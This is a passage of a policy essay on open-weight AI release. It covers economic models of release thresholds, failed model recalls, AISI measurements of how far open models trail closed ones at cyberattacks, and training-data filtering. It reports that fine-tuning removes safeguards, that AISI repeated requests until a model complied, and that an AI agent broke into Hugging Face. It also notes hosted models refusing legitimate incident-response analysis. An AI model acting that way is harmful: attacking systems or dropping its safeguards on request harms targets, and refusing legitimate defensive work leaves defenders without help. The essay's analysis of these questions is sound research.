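The pessimist's partial adoption is hard to apply to open weights, because a developer cannot publish 46% of a model. If adoption must be everywhere or nowhere and the choice is permanent, nowhere is better at a 35% chance of harm.

The size of the harm matters even more. If the damage is 100 instead of 3, a fully reversible release is worth making only if the chance of harm is below about 2%. Gans mostly has moderate harms in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and his argument is persuasive for these. It is much weaker for engineered pathogens, because the planner might learn of the danger only from the catastrophe she wanted to avoid. Gans accepts that tests before release work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do. Tests of whether a model helps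 novices probably work well for the same reason.

### Testing on a few people first

Releasing a model to everyone is an expensive way to learn if a small group would do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let a developer test a product on n users before a general release. The chance that the test produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α for n below κ, and 1 from κ upwards,

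where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If α is one half, testing on 1% of κ gives a 10% chance of learning something, and testing on a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance. The expected harm to others, by contrast, rises in proportion to the number of users, so the first testers provide the most information for the harm they cause. In Gans's model information rises in proportion too. A small release then has no advantage over a large one, which is why his planner goes all the way when she can reverse the decision.

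Guerreiro and colleagues recommend regulation in two stages. The regulator first permits a general release or requires a limited test. After the test, she permits a general release or has the product withdrawn. They show that this achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes about the risks. Taxes on expected or actual harm generally don't, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator can't see by how much. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted launch of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of limited release.

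Their result depends on being able to withdraw the product after the test, so it covers hosted access but not published weights.

Holding back publication doesn't have to mean losing much information, as in the earlier example of hosted access. But a threshold that stopped all use would block one of the main ways of finding out whether the threshold was still necessary. That would weaken the asymmetry argument's fourth premise, that waiting brings information.

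### A ceiling that rises with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines both kinds of learning. It describes a technology's progress with two numbers, the date and the technology's level. The level is how far a firm has developed or deployed the technology, which training compute or the number of users could represent. Over time, the level can rise or stay the same but never fall. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which presents an earlier model where people learn only by doing, compares this with knowing how to build a bomb, which nobody can unlearn.

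Raising the level shows what the technology does at a larger scale, and waiting gives slow effects time to appear. A side effect might show up only after the technology has spent enough time at a high level, and it might change how we interpret earlier results.

The technology is either good or harmful, and either way a higher level makes its effect on society larger. The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, who can't tell how much more the firm knows. The firm is also more eager to proceed than society would like, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

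The regulator could respond with any mixture of taxes, subsidies and bans, based on what the firm has done and on what she has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a simpler policy, an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information, and makes that path a ceiling. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the ceiling and may not go above it. As the regulator receives evidence, she decides how far to raise the ceiling next.

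Their first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. A rule's worst case is the combination of the firm's private knowledge and self-interest that would turn out worst for society under that rule.

To see why, suppose that one more step up would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, and ignore later periods. Society should take the step if the chance that the technology is good is above one half. The firm would collect the full gain but bear only half the loss, so it wants to take the step whenever that chance is above one third.

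A firm that stops below the ceiling must put the chance at less than a third, and society is then better off stopping too. A firm that puts the chance at 40% wants to continue, even though society would lose 2 on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism in their earlier paper, and the ceiling exists to contain it. Weak optimism is especially dangerous when harms are rare and extreme, as with pandemics, because each year without harm makes the firm just confident enough to continue. A tax that rises steadily with the level may never stop such a firm, and society's possible loss then has no limit.

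The ceiling won't stop every bad step, since the regulator may have favourable evidence while the firm has seen something worse. But in the worst case, the firm knows no more than she does and follows the ceiling, which gives her the same result as running the technology herself. Extra knowledge can only help on average, because the firm uses it to stop when the news is bad enough.

The example also shows why the firm should pay no tax below the ceiling. If the firm puts the chance that the technology is good at 60%, the step is worth 2 to society on average and 4 to the firm. A tax of 5 would exceed the firm's expected gain, so the firm would not take a step that benefits society on average.

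### A rule the regulator will keep to

A rule that looks good when a regulator announces it may look bad when she has to apply it. She might promise to hold a threshold for ten years whatever happens, and then find after three that the evidence favours raising it. If developers expect her to raise it in that case, the promise won't influence them much.

The second theorem addresses this problem for technologies with a finite number of possible levels. In that case, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and is time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't switch to another rule that would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some.

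Rules can fail this test in several ways. A firm that knows the regulator can change her mind may speed up or slow down to influence her next decision. She may rule out some of the firms she was worried about, so that provisions aimed at them no longer serve a purpose. Or the technology may reach a level at which she no longer wants to keep her promise. Every rule with the best guarantee has the same ceiling as the speed limit, but some add payments below it, and sooner or later she would want to change those payments. The speed limit passes the test because its ceiling is always what she would choose on the evidence she has.

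This supports loosening a threshold in steps tied to evidence, and counts against fixing the steps years in advance. The theorem assumes the regulator changes the rule only for society's benefit, so it doesn't cover political pressure, such as when a government raises a threshold because a rival country has done so.

The theorems also do not determine how high the ceiling should be, so the case for a low one has to rest on evidence about the danger. If the regulator's evidence is favourable, the path she would choose may be so steep that the ceiling never restricts anyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They add that the world may still be some distance from needing any such policy.

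In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become a good one as people develop vaccines, safety methods or new laws. This happens no faster at higher levels than at lower ones. Both theorems still hold, and the regulator has a second reason to wait, essentially the societal adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

Applying the result to AI requires strong assumptions. The regulator has to be able to measure the technology's level and prevent the firm from exceeding the ceiling. Existing thresholds mostly require safeguards above a certain point, while a speed limit forbids going above it. The model also assumes that only one firm can raise the level. If another developer can raise it outside the regulator's reach, her ceiling no longer determines the technology's level.

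### Who a restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the opposite assumption, that others will get the capability anyway, and asks who will get it first. In this scenario, a laboratory has already built a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal it, imitate it or find a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries won't go to that trouble but will misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many with few resources.

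The laboratory can choose between four policies:

- controlled access through its own servers or to approved users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later
- open weights with safeguards switched on by default
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries can remove the default safeguards, but some opportunists won't bother.

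Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D. The waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the search has already lasted. The average wait is 1/λ. With a discount rate r, the expected discounted time for which a group has the capability is

λ / [r(λ + r)].

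Discounted time with the capability increases with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In Commey's baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. At his discount rate of 35% a year, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders have 1.90.

That doesn't settle whether to release the model, because release gives it to the adversaries as well. If a model is worth q to a group, releasing it now raises the group's expected capability at a later date t by

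q × e^(−λt).

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute at that date. After one year at the baseline rates, that chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders. For opportunists, who hardly look for substitutes, it is close to 100%. The group that gains most from a release may therefore be the one that controlled access was successfully holding back.

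A simple version of the model, in which harm is proportional to capability, gives a precise point at which release becomes better. Let c be society's net loss from release if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Let θ be that loss as a share of all the discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. Release is better than controlled access if λ_S exceeds

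λ* = r × θ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, λ* equals the discount rate of 0.35, so release is better when adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, the limit falls to about nine months.

Such a point may not exist. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and permanent losses are enough to justify control, however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, the benefits of openness justify release even if those adversaries never find a substitute. How quickly a hostile state could copy a model is therefore only part of the argument, although debates about open weights often concentrate on it.

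In the extreme case, the adversary already has a substitute, so controlled access does not stop that adversary and may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is similar to the earlier example, where a rule restricted honest users while criminals went elsewhere. Controlled access can then be justified only by what it prevents others from doing.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, and that the case does not show that releasing more weights would have prevented the attack.

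### When a head start works

A defender-first window sounds like a good compromise, but having early access to a model doesn't protect anyone until defenders have used it to find flaws and installed the fixes. They have to do this before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts for τ years, the chance that they succeed is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

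The fraction is the chance that, if the window never closes, defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute. The second factor is the chance that either event happens before the window closes.

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending the window hardly helps, since even a permanent one would succeed only about 11% of the time. If defenders worked five times as fast, a one-year window would succeed about 38% of the time. At Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year, it would succeed about 70% of the time.

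A long window is therefore poor evidence of a real head start. Commey recommends tying release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. The formula describes one representative defender and ignores leaks from the selected group and patches that don't work, so the true figure could be lower. It also leaves out other defenders who find substitutes on their own during the window.

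### What the simulation found

Commey compares all four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted weights last. He caps the window at two years and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

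The baseline values are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data, so he varied thirteen inputs over a range of values and repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came out best most often, in 43.6% of the combinations, followed by a defender-first window (31.3%) and controlled access (18.3%). Minimally restricted weights came out best in only 6.8%.

These percentages measure how much of the chosen range of inputs favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be right. The choice of range can make controlled access look like a fringe option or a leading one. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access came out best at only 7.7% of the points. When he widened them, it came out best at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% with the narrow ranges to 10.6% with the wide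 ones.

The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. The table gives the share of points at which controlled access wins when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its original range while the others vary.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-off losses from controlled access, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
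| Speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

Opportunistic misuse has the largest effect. The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters about as much as possible losses from the controlled system, and much less than the benefits of access. Safeguarded open weights gain most when additional defenders are productive, with the share of points at which they are the best option rising from 26.8% to 60.4%. Many results are close, including 118 near ties among the 642 points at which a defender-first window is the best option.

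Commey keeps some assumptions fixed throughout. One is a 35% discount rate, at which harm two years from now counts for about half as much as harm today. A lower rate would make a delay of a year or two less important relative to lasting effects. Another is the ranking of policies by general benefits, with minimally restricted weights highest and controlled access lowest. Commey varies only the size of the differences, and calls this ranking his most consequential structural assumption.

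### Controlling the technology or only one copy of it

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper controls how far the technology goes, while the laboratory in Commey's controls only its own model. This explains most of the difference between their conclusions. A ceiling preserves the choice to stop at a given level if a government can bind every developer able to reach it. If the government can bind only one of several, the most advanced developer determines the level reached, and the ceiling delays the bound developer's users only until they find a substitute.

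In both models, spread is hard to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a fixed constraint, which supports the first premise of the asymmetry argument and, by making it valuable to wait for information, the fourth. They assume the fifth premise, that the threshold delays spread. Commey allows large enough benefits to outweigh the irreversibility of release, and treats the fifth premise as the main uncertainty. His model also weakens the third premise, that society can recover the costs of restriction, because an attack that a withheld model would have helped to stop may do permanent damage.

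His model still gives some support to restriction. A threshold that fails to delay a foreign intelligence service may delay thousands of people with less skill and patience. Those people may also be unable to use an open foreign model instead. For example, the recommended set-up for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company published in July 2026, requires at least 64 specialised processors. A regulator therefore has to ask who can use a capability, because asking whether it is already available is too vague.

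Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm is always keener to proceed than society, so that if it goes slower than the ceiling allows, the reason is bad news about the technology. But Commey points out that a laboratory earning money from hosted access may keep its weights private to protect that income, even when releasing them would help defenders more than attackers. The regulator would then learn nothing about the danger from the laboratory's caution, and couldn't use a ceiling to make it release anything. He adds that a company may also publish weights to undercut a competitor and leave others to deal with the misuse.

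Choosing between the two economic models for a particular threshold requires knowing how long each group would take to find a substitute, which Commey says nobody has measured. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one at four to seven months for cyber skills, but this is only a rough guide. A criminal with a stolen copy may have a substitute sooner, and a hospital without the hardware or staff to run an open model may take years longer.

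## Observed spread: what happens after weights or methods become public

No one has measured the waiting times in Commey's model, but there is a public record of what happened when developers released a model and then tried to withdraw it.

### Attempts to recall a model

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the model, which let users share the files directly with each other. CyberScoop reported that anyone could soon download the model easily through several torrents. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, to take down copies, and two weeks later it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to take down a script that fetched them. Both sites complied, but no single company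 could take down the torrents, and there is no reliable count of the copies that survived. Meta never recovered the first model, but it had less reason to try after July, when it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers released on 15 April 2024 and deleted within hours. The next day, the team said in a statement quoted by Android Authority that it had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere. In June 2026, the team's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM*, listed no public models. But one re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in one month that summer, more than two years after the recall.

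On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. It removed the code eleven days later, explaining on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The largest version also disappeared from Microsoft's account. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies, traces its copy of that version to an upload on 4 September, the day before the removal. By the following May, a compressed version, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, was getting 1,890 downloads a month. Someone also retrained a copy, *vibevoice hindi 7b*, to speak Hindi. The recall was only partial, because Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection still lists a smaller model from the same family.

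Microsoft (2026) released an image generator called Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026 and removed it from Hugging Face soon afterwards. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* offers an unaltered copy downloaded around 30 July, which M-vdBerg promises to delete if a rights holder objects. M-vdBerg gives no reason for Microsoft's decision, which may have been unrelated to safety.

Giving notice of a removal seems to make the spread worse. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Some users had been using these models to make pornography without those people's consent. Civitai allowed a short period before it took the models down. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than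 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face.

None of these removals reached every copy, so the first premise of the asymmetry argument, that spread cannot be undone, holds up well for published weights. Meta could complain of unauthorised distribution, but recall was harder still for Microsoft, which had released WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under licences that allow anyone to pass the files on. Searching for identical files would not be enough either, because a derivative can keep the ability that caused concern under a different name and with different weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model.

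The record probably overrepresents failed withdrawals, because a model withdrawn before anyone saved it would leave no mirror to find and little for a journalist to report. Withdrawal may therefore work for some obscure models. It is less likely to work for a model with a dangerous ability, because somebody would very likely want to keep it, and one surviving copy is enough for it to spread again.

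Takedowns may still make an AI model less likely to reach people who would use it from the developer's own page but wouldn't look for a mirror. That group includes many of the opportunists in Commey's model and few of the sophisticated adversaries.

The harm done by the surviving copies is much harder to measure. Three months after the LLaMA leak, two US senators wrote to Meta for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), warning that the model would always be available to bad actors. They expected fraud, spam and cybercrime, but the use they could cite was people generating profiles and automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. Microsoft said that people had misused VibeVoice but gave no figures or examples. Download counts don't help much either, because they combine researchers, hobbyists, criminals and automated programs that repeatedly fetch the same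 files. The Civitai models are the exception, because they were made specifically to generate images of real people. For the others, the evidence shows that the copies are permanent but not whether their permanence matters.

### Methods and practical ability

Weights are files, so anyone with enough storage can download an exact copy on the day of release. The methods used to build a model usually take longer to spread, because another laboratory has to understand them and pay for its own training. But a developer has even less chance of recalling methods than weights.

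In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. It also released six smaller models trained to imitate R1. In Commey's view, this meant the availability of capable reasoning models no longer depended on the release decisions of any single American laboratory. If DeepSeek had recovered every copy the next day, its competitors would still have known what to try and that it worked. It is unclear how long they would have needed to build a similar model from the paper alone, because they also had the weights.

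Others can also obtain part of a developer's method, or of the ability it produced, without the developer publishing anything. Soon after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest version of LLaMA on examples written by one of OpenAI's hosted models. The resulting model, Alpaca, performed comparably to the OpenAI model at modest cost. Stanford took its public chatbot down shortly after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers, but the method for training it was already public.

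Something similar may have happened since on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling Anthropic's models. It suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models. A model trained this way can learn only from the answers it gets, and hosted models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. The accusation is not proof, but if it is right, cutting off Moonshot's access now would not remove what its model has already learned.

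People who have a model's weights still need software and hardware that can run it. A week after the LLaMA leak, an independent programmer released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers. That probably did more for practical access than another torrent would have. Models released since then vary widely in the hardware they need. Commey notes that the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* describes a test of the withdrawn speech model on one consumer graphics card, where it used about 13 gigabytes and produced 52 seconds of speech in roughly nine seconds. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware, with a recommended minimum of 64 specialised processors.

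People without the hardware to run a large model can often pay a company to run it for them. Featherless, for example, hosts *alpindale/WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a version of the 141-billion-parameter model that Microsoft deleted, for customers who could not run it at home. A hosting company could monitor its users and refuse some of them, so a government worried about a very large open model might achieve more by regulating hosts than by trying to remove copies. This would not work for a speech model that runs on a gaming computer, because people can use it without a host.

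The release date is therefore a poor guide to when a given group gained an ability. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day of the announcement, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access. Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when each group of interest could use it in practice. The last date is the one that matters for a threshold, and the hardest to find out.

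### How far open models trail closed ones

The best current measurements concern cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matches each open model with a closed one of similar ability and counts the months between their release dates. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and on simulations of whole attacks on computer networks. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

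| Test | Open model | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, similar performance | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, similar performance | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, similar performance | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5, better performance | More than 7 months |

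AISI's overall figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested for these skills. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model can also get stuck in them because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

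In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The gap seems to be closing, although the newer range rests on two models and AISI has not published the older results for each model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on outside data, puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months and finds that it has narrowed over two years. Epoch AI's range of 5 to 22 months in 2024 also suggests narrowing, but the three sources' methods differ too much to calculate a rate.

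Later in July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't convert the results into a lag in months. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading closed models managed to run code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

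How far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models depends on whether one counts first successes or reliable ones. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular looked at first successes on a different set of long attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of them by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had followed by the summer. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead at completing hard operations. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. Repeated attempts are harder to hide on real networks, where a failure can set off an alarm, than in the simulation, which had no alarms or defenders.

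A lag measured this way is also backward-looking, because it gives the age of the closed model that today's open models can match. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match those advances after the same lag.

The relevant delay for an attacker could be much shorter than any of these figures. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Someone planning a crime may therefore find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger hosted one that refuses to help, and would then gain the ability as soon as the open model is released. People who can't break into a network themselves would take longer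 to use the ability, if they could use it at all, because the simulated attack begins with the intruder already inside.

The figures also do not isolate the effect of a capability threshold. Some lag would exist without any rule, since closed developers also keep their weights private to earn money from them, and open developers may trail because they have less computing power. Measuring how much a threshold adds to the lag would require knowing when the same models would have come out without it.

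### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Open models are catching up, and they are also cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI puts the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, or about a forty-fifth as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

For the simulated network attack, AISI priced a run of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) at about $85 for either version of Opus, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

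These are advertised prices, which include each company's chosen profit margin, and AISI ran the open models through other providers. The fall in the underlying cost could therefore be larger or smaller than the drop from $12.50 to $0.28, by an unknown amount. An attacker also has expenses that model prices don't cover, such as hiring skilled staff and gaining access to the target.

Over longer periods, falling hardware requirements are more informative than token prices. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models will always need a lot of computing power,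 so a government can track the few companies able to train them. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed level, and more people can afford a model with that ability each year.

She uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to explain why she thinks this defeats permanent restriction. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

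### Adaptation buffers and the loss of control

Toner concludes that thresholds and other restrictions can only delay the spread of AI capabilities. This is the most common objection to them, but she still thinks they have value. Open-source advocates often argue only that restriction will fail, which she says does nothing about the attacks. She proposes treating the delay as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, and stockpiling protective equipment. For cyberattacks, she suggests that defenders could use the best closed models to build better tools, and operators of power grids and other infrastructure could rework their security. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either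 field.

The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee an ability, which may be well before any model has it. Suppose they can foresee it a year before the first closed model has it, and open models follow five months after that. Defenders then have 17 months. Better forecasting can lengthen the buffer, as can a rule that delays open release. If the rule adds six months, defenders have 23 months, which is enough to patch a great deal of software but probably not to develop and license a new vaccine.

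Toner's position is closer to the asymmetry argument than her title suggests. She opposes an indefinite regime like the one Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed, which would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and require safeguards. But she favours companies keeping their most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Her argument supports loosening a threshold slowly. It also implies that a threshold on a fixed ability is useful only for a limited time, and that the restriction will bring little benefit if nobody uses that time to work on defence.

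AISI agrees that the gap gives defenders time to prepare, but it puts more emphasis on the end of the gap, when publishing the weights leaves the provider unable to block misuse. It calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible. In its tests, the refusals built into the open models did little to make up for the provider's lost control. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied.

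On this view, an ability that spreads through hosted models is much less serious than one that spreads through weights, even if the same number of people end up with access. The senators made a similar case after the LLaMA leak, arguing that a company can update a central model in response to abuse. They also admitted that criminals had used ChatGPT, a hosted product, to write malware and phishing messages. A provider's control therefore helps but is far from complete, and a threshold that permits hosting but forbids publication preserves only as much protection as the provider can and will supply.

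This loss of control is also part of why honest users want open weights. AISI lists among their benefits that a provider can't change or discontinue them, and that users can keep their data private. A hospital or a research group may choose an open model because nobody can take it away. A release that gives them that assurance also prevents the developer from recalling the model from a criminal.

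Toner lists ways her strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new dangers arrive together, or the operators of critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to change how they work. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A model that its developer had correctly judged safe to publish would then become dangerous, and the buffer for that ability would end before anyone knew it had started.

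## Experiments: can weights be made safer before release, and how much do they help novices

A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, so its last chance to limit the harm is before release. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and it can test how dangerous the model could become once others have it. Researchers have also begun to measure how much models help people who lack the skills to do harm on their own.

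### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Developers usually train a model on a huge range of text first and teach it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can undo such safeguards with enough further training. Researchers have developed methods to make the safeguards harder to remove, and they often report that these methods withstand training on thousands of examples. But when other teams attacked them, even the best lasted only several hundred steps (updates of the weights). The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

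Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and, for the others, removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a small classifier could then clear harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

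The researchers tested the models with questions on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

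The researchers then trained the filtered models on what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. This isn't much training in absolute terms, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can manage thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, because their research collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

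The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. But the model could still help a novice by explaining a passage she doesn't understand.

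It is also unclear how well the method works on large models. The models tested were weak for their size, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can keep a model ignorant of it, but that removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent a tendency such as toxic language has no lasting effect. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

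### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

Moonshot tried filtering out hacking data on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the practice tasks used in later training. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

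| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

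One reason may be that the filtering came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the material. Another may be that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The scores don't show which explanation is right or how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore.

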